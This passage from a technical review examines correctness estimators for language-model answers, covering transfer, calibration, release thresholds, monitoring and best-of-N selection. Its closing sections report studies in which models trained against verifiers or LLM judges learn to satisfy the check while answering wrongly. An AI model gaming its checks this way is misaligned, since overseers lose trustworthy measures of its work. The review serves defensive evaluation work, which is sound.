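It is less clear that every other target answered only new questions. The paper states that no test question appears in the training data. But it describes a 198-question version of GPQA, so a 15% test split would contain about 30 questions, and the detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B cover 100. Unless the extra questions came from a larger version of GPQA, Pinocchio had already been trained on other models' answers to most of the 100. This would make transfer look easier than it is, although Pinocchio's AUROC on those questions was only 0.598.

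These results are also pooled across benchmarks. When each of the seven text benchmarks from the earlier comparison with repeated sampling is scored separately, Pinocchio averages 0.745 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.796 for target models it was trained on. The drop of about 0.05 is close to that in the pooled results, though the Llama average is based partly on very few correct answers.

### Transfer with consistency features

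The logistic regression of Pedapati and colleagues, which is based on how much a target model's answers vary, transfers between models even more easily. They trained it on one model's answers and applied it to another's on the same dataset. With four question-answering datasets and four models, this gave 48 combinations of dataset, source model and target model. AUROC was on average only 0.02 lower than with a classifier trained on the target's own answers. A classifier trained on Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.95 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.96 for one trained on GPT-4's. The largest loss was 0.08, when a classifier trained on Llama 2 13B's answers was applied to Flan-UL2's answers to CoQA.

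This kind of transfer is less demanding for the classifier than for an estimator such as Pinocchio, which has to detect a wrong answer from an unfamiliar model in one pass over the text. The classifier has only about ten weights to transfer, and the user measures the new model's consistency directly by collecting 25 answers to every question.

Pedapati and colleagues expect transfer between datasets to be harder, partly because only some datasets include a passage. Their transfer results cover ranking but not calibration error.

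### One target model or several

Multi-target training also helps with target models that are already in the training set. Xiao and colleagues compared their multi-target estimator with estimators trained on one model each. The table gives averages over the target models:

| Benchmark | Target models tested | AUROC: single-target | AUROC: multi-target | ECE: single-target | ECE: multi-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
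| MMLU | 8 | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | 8 | 0.869 | 0.901 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Spider | 2 | 0.870 | 0.910 | 0.030 | 0.028 |

The multi-target estimator ranked answers better in all 18 comparisons. Gains on MMLU ranged from 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.064 for Qwen2.5-72B. The estimator also improved on Spider, where the answers are database queries, so the benefit isn't limited to factual questions.

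One likely reason is that different models' answers to the same question force the estimator to learn more than how hard the question is, as repeated answers from one model also do.

Part of the gain comes from longer training, because one pass over eight models' answers makes eight times as many updates as one pass over a single model's. The advantage of multi-target training for Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018 when training continued until the validation loss began to rise. A developer with only one target model can therefore recover some of the benefit by training longer.

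### Choosing which models to learn from

Hayes and colleagues report that training on three target models instead of one raises AUROC by 0.12 to 0.21. This overstates the value of variety, because they tested the single-source estimators on unfamiliar target models and the three-source estimator on models it had trained on. A separate experiment, in which they trained on two models and tested on the third, allows a fairer comparison:

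| Target model | Better of two single sources | Both sources | Both sources and the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.715 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.776 | 0.790 | 0.873 |
| Average | 0.744 | 0.843 | 0.877 |

When the training data excluded the target model's answers, adding a second source model raised the average by about 0.10. Adding the target's own answers raised it by another 0.03, nearly all of it from the gain when Qwen3.5-397B was the target. The two GPT models come from the same company and may make similar mistakes, so training on one could help predict the other's errors, while Qwen3.5-397B had no counterpart from its own company. Each added source also brought more training answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more answers.

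The choice of sources matters as much as their number. Hayes and colleagues measured the mean AUROC on 11 unfamiliar models as they added weaker sources to the four strongest:

| Sources | Training answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3 | 19,505 | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5-mini | 24,089 | 0.778 |
| The same four, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B | 32,419 | 0.814 |

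GPT-5-mini alone raised the mean by 0.129 while increasing the number of answers by less than a quarter. The researchers' data-size experiment showed little benefit beyond 5,000 answers, so the extra answers are unlikely to explain so large a gain. The weaker model's mistakes probably explain it. A strong model rarely makes the simple errors common in a 7-billion-parameter model, and an estimator trained without examples of these errors labelled wrong may not recognise them.

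Most of the unfamiliar models in this test are small or older than the strong sources, which favours weaker sources. A developer who expects to replace one frontier model with the next might gain less. Testing the three weaker sources alone would help, since the table doesn't show what the four strong models contribute to transfer.

### Why the ranking survives when the probabilities don't

A new target model or task usually changes the share of answers that are right. If right answers and wrong answers each look the same as before, the odds formula from the discussion of training targets applies: each answer's odds change in proportion to the target model's overall odds of being right. Suppose an estimator learned from a target model that was right half the time. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the odds should be four times higher, at 16 to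 1, which is a probability of 0.94. For a model that is right 20% of the time, they should be four times lower, at 1 to 1, or 0.5:

| Score learned at 50% accuracy | Correct probability at 80% accuracy | Correct probability at 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The formula multiplies every answer's odds by the same number. This changes every probability in the table but keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

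A change in the target model's accuracy can by itself produce a large calibration error. Suppose a target model is right 50% of the time, and the estimator gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. The estimator is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.80. If it scores the same shares of right and wrong answers at 0.8 for a target model that is right 20% of the time, 32% of answers get 0.8, and half of those are right. The other 68% get 0.2, and 6% of those are right. AUROC is still 0.80, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.19.

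Pinocchio's results are similar. About half of its training answers were correct, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 21% of the difficult text questions correctly. On four other open models, Pinocchio had AUROCs of about 0.8 and calibration errors of 0.21 to 0.30. If those models were about as accurate as Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in accuracy from the training data could account for most of the calibration error.

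The order of the scores is reliable only within one target model and one kind of task. Suppose a service uses two target models, one right 80% of the time and the other 20%, and scores both with the estimator above. A score of 0.6 for the stronger model's answer corresponds to a true probability of 0.86, while a score of 0.8 for the weaker model's answer corresponds to 0.5, so the answer with the lower score is more likely to be correct. The service must recalibrate the scores separately for each target model before comparing them.

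The assumption behind the formula can also fail. A new model may write wrong answers in the careful style that marked right answers in training, or a new task may involve facts the estimator hasn't learned. The order of the scores then changes too, and no correction based on the scores alone can restore it.

### Recalibrating after a move

If the assumption holds, the developer needs to estimate only one number, the target model's accuracy on the new questions. Platt scaling can make the same correction. When the developer fits it to the log odds, multiplying the odds by four moves the curve sideways by log 4, about 1.39, without changing its slope. Platt scaling can also adjust the slope, so it can correct scores that have become too extreme or too cautious.

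Hayes and colleagues recalibrated Pinocchio for four unfamiliar models. They fitted the curves on 100 graded answers, measured the error on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits:

| Target model | AUROC | ECE: unadjusted | ECE: Platt | ECE: isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
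| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| Pooled | 0.810 | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

Recalibrating with 100 labels removed 71% of the pooled error using Platt scaling and 78% using isotonic regression. Some error is unavoidable with so few labels. If the target model's true accuracy is 20%, an estimate from 100 answers is typically off by about three percentage points, and that error carries over to the recalibrated scores. The TriviaQA test has about 700 labels, which reduces the typical error to about one point.

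Isotonic regression's lead over Platt scaling may be smaller than it looks. With 100 examples, isotonic regression produces only a few distinct scores. These fill fewer of the 15 groups used to compute the error, so chance differences have less effect on the result. In the test on excluded subject areas, which also used about 100 labels, Platt scaling reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.050, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.080. Adding the target model's stated confidence to the isotonic version lowered its error only to 0.065. A developer with few labels can therefore start with Platt scaling.

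Developers can use the same graded sample to check whether recalibration is enough. Hayes and colleagues advise them to measure both ranking and calibration on answers from the intended use, recalibrate if only the probabilities have shifted, and fine-tune the estimator if the ranking has also worsened. A hundred answers give only a rough check of the ranking. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so this sample could reveal a fall to chance level but not a drop of 0.05.

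### Whether tasks or models are the harder move

The two main studies seem to disagree. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their estimator generalises better to new model families than to new datasets. Pinocchio's AUROC fell by 0.002 on excluded benchmarks and by 0.048 on unfamiliar models, which suggests the opposite.

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Xiao and colleagues based their conclusion on classification accuracy and calibration error, but their estimator did well by AUROC on both TriviaQA and the two new models. Pinocchio's figures of 0.002 and 0.048 refer only to ranking. Its calibration error was large for both the four new models (0.259) and the excluded subject areas (0.271).

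The studies also differ in how far their new tasks and target models were from the training data. MMLU covers only one format and one kind of question, so TriviaQA is a bigger change for an estimator trained only on MMLU than a new benchmark is for an estimator trained on 15 others. The change in target models was larger for Pinocchio, which was trained mainly on frontier models and then tested on Mistral-7B, than for the MMLU estimator, whose new targets, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, resemble the models it was trained on.

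Hayes and colleagues also found a change of task harder than a change of model when they excluded whole subject areas to make the task change larger. Both studies therefore suggest that a new kind of task is the greater risk to ranking, while a new model from a familiar range of ability mostly shifts the probabilities. The evidence is thin because one study's result comes from a single pair of benchmarks and the other study does not report the relevant AUROC. A direct test would change the task and the target model separately and then together for one estimator, and report AUROC within each benchmark as well as calibration error.

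## Setting thresholds and catching failures in use

The simplest use of a score is to decide whether to release an answer or send it to a person. Let R be the cost of a review and E the cost of releasing a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, while reviewing it costs R. Releasing is cheaper when

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

If a review costs 5 and a released error costs 100, the threshold is 0.95. If an error costs 20 instead, the threshold falls to 0.75.

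The rule assumes that reviewers correct every wrong answer. If they correct only a share h of them, a review prevents less harm, so hE replaces E in the formula. With h = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.94.

### When calibration matters

A threshold based on costs needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose answers that score 0.96 are right only 85% of the time. The rule releases them at an expected cost of 15 each, although a review would have cost 5. This can happen even when the calibration error over all answers is low, because the scores can still be miscalibrated near the threshold.

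A team that reviews the lowest-scored answers first needs only a good ranking. If it can check 200 of the day's 1,000 answers, it takes the 200 with the lowest scores, and halving every score would not change which ones it picks. The probabilities themselves matter when some errors cause larger losses than others. An answer with a 0.9 probability of being correct has an expected loss of 100 if an error would cause a loss of 1,000. An answer with a 0.5 probability has an expected loss of 25 if an error would cause a loss of 50, so the team should check the first answer before the second.

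Some developers set a limit on the error rate among released answers instead of working from costs. This can hide very unreliable answers just above the threshold. Hayes and colleagues tested several thresholds on 1,006 answers to science and general-knowledge benchmarks, as an illustration of medical use. The last column follows from their figures and is approximate:

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong, among all released | Wrong, among those scoring below the next threshold |
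|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 19.3% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 13.2% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 10.4% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 7.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 4.1% | 4% (no higher threshold) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the overall error rate from 4.1% to 7.7%, but about 22% of the newly released answers are wrong. With the costs above, releasing one of these answers has an expected cost of 22, compared with 5 for reviewing it.

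### How many answers a threshold releases

On the main test set, Pinocchio could release about a third of the answers at most if no more than 10% of them were to be wrong:

| Target model | Released at no more than 10% error | Released at no more than 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26.9% | 21.3% |

These figures are probably optimistic, because Hayes and colleagues do not mention using separate data to choose the thresholds. The samples are also small. Each target model has about 650 answers, so 14.4% is about 94 answers, of which at most four were wrong. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. With four wrong answers, a developer would need a sample of about 180 released answers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

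Hayes and colleagues also report that reaching 95% system accuracy requires reviewing 78–79% of answers when the lowest-scored are reviewed first, and 100% when the order is random. If reviewers correct every error, these figures are higher than the paper's other results imply. The target models got about 47% of answers wrong, so reviewing a random 89% would leave errors in only about 5% of all answers. In the paper's three-tier routing test, the top tier held 34–43% of answers, and its errors made up 3.5–4.9% of all answers, so reviewing only the other 57–66% would reach 95% accuracy. The paper may be measuring accuracy only among unreviewed answers, which random review would not improve. That would explain the 100% figure.

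On either reading, people still check most of the answers, mainly because the target models were right only about half the time. At the 10% error limit, Pinocchio releases about half of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones. At the same rates, for a target model that is right 90% of the time, it would release 46% of all answers, and 1.3% of those would be wrong. The real result could be worse, since Pinocchio is worse at ranking answers on easier benchmarks.

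The target models' stated confidence is much less useful than Pinocchio for flagging errors. A common measure for this is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Pinocchio's best F1 was 0.782. Stated confidence combined with response length reached 0.650, only slightly better than flagging every answer, which would score about 0.64.

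Xiao and colleagues tested estimators for deciding which of Llama3-70B's answers to release. When at most 5% of released answers could be wrong, their multi-target estimator gave 30.0% more coverage (the share of answers released) than Llama3-70B's own confidence. The paper doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Llama3-70B's confidence is also a weak baseline, because it ranks MMLU answers little better than chance. The 10.8% gain over a single-target estimator is a better measure of what training on several models adds.

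### Assumed savings in health and finance

Hayes and colleagues estimate how much money routing by score could save, but assume the costs and the reviewers' behaviour instead of measuring them. In the health example, a physician's review costs $25, a nurse's $10 and an automated response $0.50. The modelled cost of handling 1,006 questions falls from $25,150 to $11,654, and 26 wrong answers are released. In the finance example, the reviews cost $50 and $20. The modelled cost of 1,930 questions falls from $96,500 to $60,244, and 27 wrong answers are released.

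Neither total includes the cost of the released errors. If reviewers catch every other error, the saving disappears once the average released error costs about $520 in health or about $1,340 in finance, and a wrong medical answer or a bad trade could easily cost more.

Both samples also contain about twice as many answers as the held-out sets the paper lists for the same benchmarks. The paper doesn't explain where the extra answers came from. If some were in the training data, the number of released errors is too low.

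### Where the scores fail

Of the 1,953 test answers, 48 were wrong but got a Pinocchio score above 0.9. Almost half of these 48 came from four image benchmarks, where the target model had written a plausible answer that didn't match the picture. Pinocchio was also weak on the specialist benchmarks for professional subjects, chemistry and graduate-level science (PRBench, ChemBench and GPQA), where 17–22% of wrong answers scored above 0.8 and would be released at that threshold.

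Low scores on correct answers waste reviewers' time, as with the 68 correct answers that scored below 0.1. On the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam, where correct answers were rare, 50–63% of them scored below 0.2.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A fluent wrong answer gets a high score | Only when someone grades released answers |
| A terse correct answer gets a low score | Reviewers keep approving low-scored answers without changes |
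| The developer scores single reasoning steps | Right and wrong steps get similar scores (AUROC 0.53) |
| The provider changes the target model without notice | Answers to a fixed set of questions change in content or accuracy |
| Users start asking different questions | Topics shift, and accuracy at a given score changes |

The result on single steps matters for agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Hayes and colleagues propose using the score to decide whether an agent may send an email or execute a trade. But their coverage figures come from complete answers to benchmark questions, and an action in the middle of a task may be more like a single reasoning step. A developer would need to test the estimator on graded actions before using it this way.

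A change in the target model can sharply raise the error rate among released answers while the scores look almost normal. In the example above, the threshold releases half of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones. If the target model's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the share of answers released falls only from 46% to 41%, but the error rate among them rises from 1.3% to 2.9%.

### A monitoring routine

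1. Grade a random sample of all answers at regular intervals, including released ones.
2. Compute AUROC and ECE separately for each target model and each main kind of question.
3. Compare both with their values at launch, allowing for sampling error.
4. If only ECE has worsened, recalibrate. If AUROC has fallen, retrain the estimator on new graded answers.
5. Set the threshold again and check it on graded answers that played no part in choosing it.

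The sample has to include released answers because the review queue contains only low-scored ones, so its reviewers never see a wrong answer that scored 0.97. Logging more scores doesn't reveal these errors either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result for models trained on rewards from an automatic checker, called a verifier. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, its records have the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Only outside information about correctness can distinguish the two cases.

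Releasing answers without review is meant to avoid checking every one, so a developer might grade all the reviewed answers but only one in 20 of the released ones. The developer then has to count each graded released answer 20 times when computing AUROC and ECE. Computing AUROC on released answers alone would be misleading, because their scores cover a narrow range, which makes them harder to rank.

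A sample of 200 released answers should contain about 10 errors if the error rate is 5% and about 20 if it has doubled, which is usually enough to notice. Checking how well the predictor ranks answers takes more data. For a target model that is right 90% of the time, 400 answers contain only about 40 errors, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.06. Confirming a small drop in AUROC may therefore take several rounds of grading.

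A fixed set of questions with known answers gives an earlier warning of changes to the target model. The developer sends them to the API every day and compares the accuracy and style of the answers with previous runs. This check can't detect a change in what users ask, so it doesn't replace the random sample.

### Choosing the highest-scored answer

A developer can generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. This can help when N is small. Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to choose among three target models' answers to each question and got 67.4% accuracy, which they report as a 5.4% improvement over the best single model.

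As the number of candidates grows, the method more often finds answers that the estimator misjudges. Suppose the target model answers correctly half the time, and the estimator gives its top score of 0.95 to 50% of correct answers and 2.5% of wrong ones. In ordinary use, 95% of the answers with that score are correct, so the score is calibrated.

Now suppose the target model answers a hard question correctly only 1% of the time. In 0.5% of attempts the answer is right and gets the top score, and in about 2.5% it is wrong and gets the top score, so a single attempt gets the top score only about 3% of the time. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 95% chance of producing at least one top-scoring answer. But an answer picked from those with the top score has only a 17% chance of being right, even though its score is 0.95.

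The same thing happens if a system regenerates low-scoring answers until one passes the threshold. The developer should therefore measure accuracy and calibration on the answers that the whole procedure selects, allowing as many attempts as the deployed system does.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect with a reward model trained on human preferences. Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers:

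| Benchmark | Reward model: best N | Reward model: N = 512 | With penalty: best N | With penalty: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

According to Yu and colleagues, the decline occurs because a reward model is reliable only on typical answers and a larger N produces more unusual ones. To penalize unusual answers, they trained a small network on ordinary answers to reproduce the reward model's hidden states. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward.

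On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing answers by the penalty alone gave 22.1% accuracy at N = 512, twice that of combining the penalty with the reward. The reward model lowered accuracy there, perhaps because it had learned preferences rather than correctness. An estimator trained on correctness labels might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this rise and fall in true quality is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. It proposes tuning the strength of selection to keep true quality near its peak, which for best-of-N means limiting the number of candidates.

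Filtering candidates by a verifier's score before choosing one doesn't prevent the choice of bad candidates that the verifier missed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a rule for robots that discarded every action a verifier predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the best task score. As the number of candidate actions grew, the rule more often chose unsafe actions that the verifier had missed, and no rule based only on the verifier's predictions could have removed those actions.

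### Training the target model on the score

Training a target model to get higher scores can cause the same problem, and the effect builds up over time. Training reinforces any answer that raises the score, including wrong answers that the estimator accepts.

Moya and colleagues showed in a deliberately simple test that a model can learn to satisfy a verifier while getting most answers wrong. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

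Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the problem in a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with an LLM judge awarding credit for each item on a list of criteria. Three stronger models checked the results but took no part in training. The table gives the share of newly earned credits that all three rejected:

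| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450. A better judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

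These judges were prompted language models, so the results may not carry over exactly to trained estimators. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that verifiers that output a verdict directly were harder to exploit than those that wrote out a judgement. External estimators also output a verdict directly, which may give them some protection. But the study found that model-based verifiers could be more accurate than fixed rules in ordinary tests and still be easier to exploit in training, so a high AUROC on existing answers doesn't show that an estimator is safe to train against.

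Hayes and colleagues suggest using Pinocchio to choose pairs of better and worse answers for preference tuning. They report 88.8% accuracy for the chosen pairs, but no results from a model trained on them.

Grading new answers during training can limit the damage. Moya and colleagues graded some of the accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. In the final model, 97.2% of answers were correct when they graded every accepted answer, and 95.2% were correct when they graded a quarter. The grader in this toy task was always right, unlike most real graders. A developer who trains on an estimator's score should also use a different estimator for release decisions, because training has pushed the target model toward answers that the first one scores highly.
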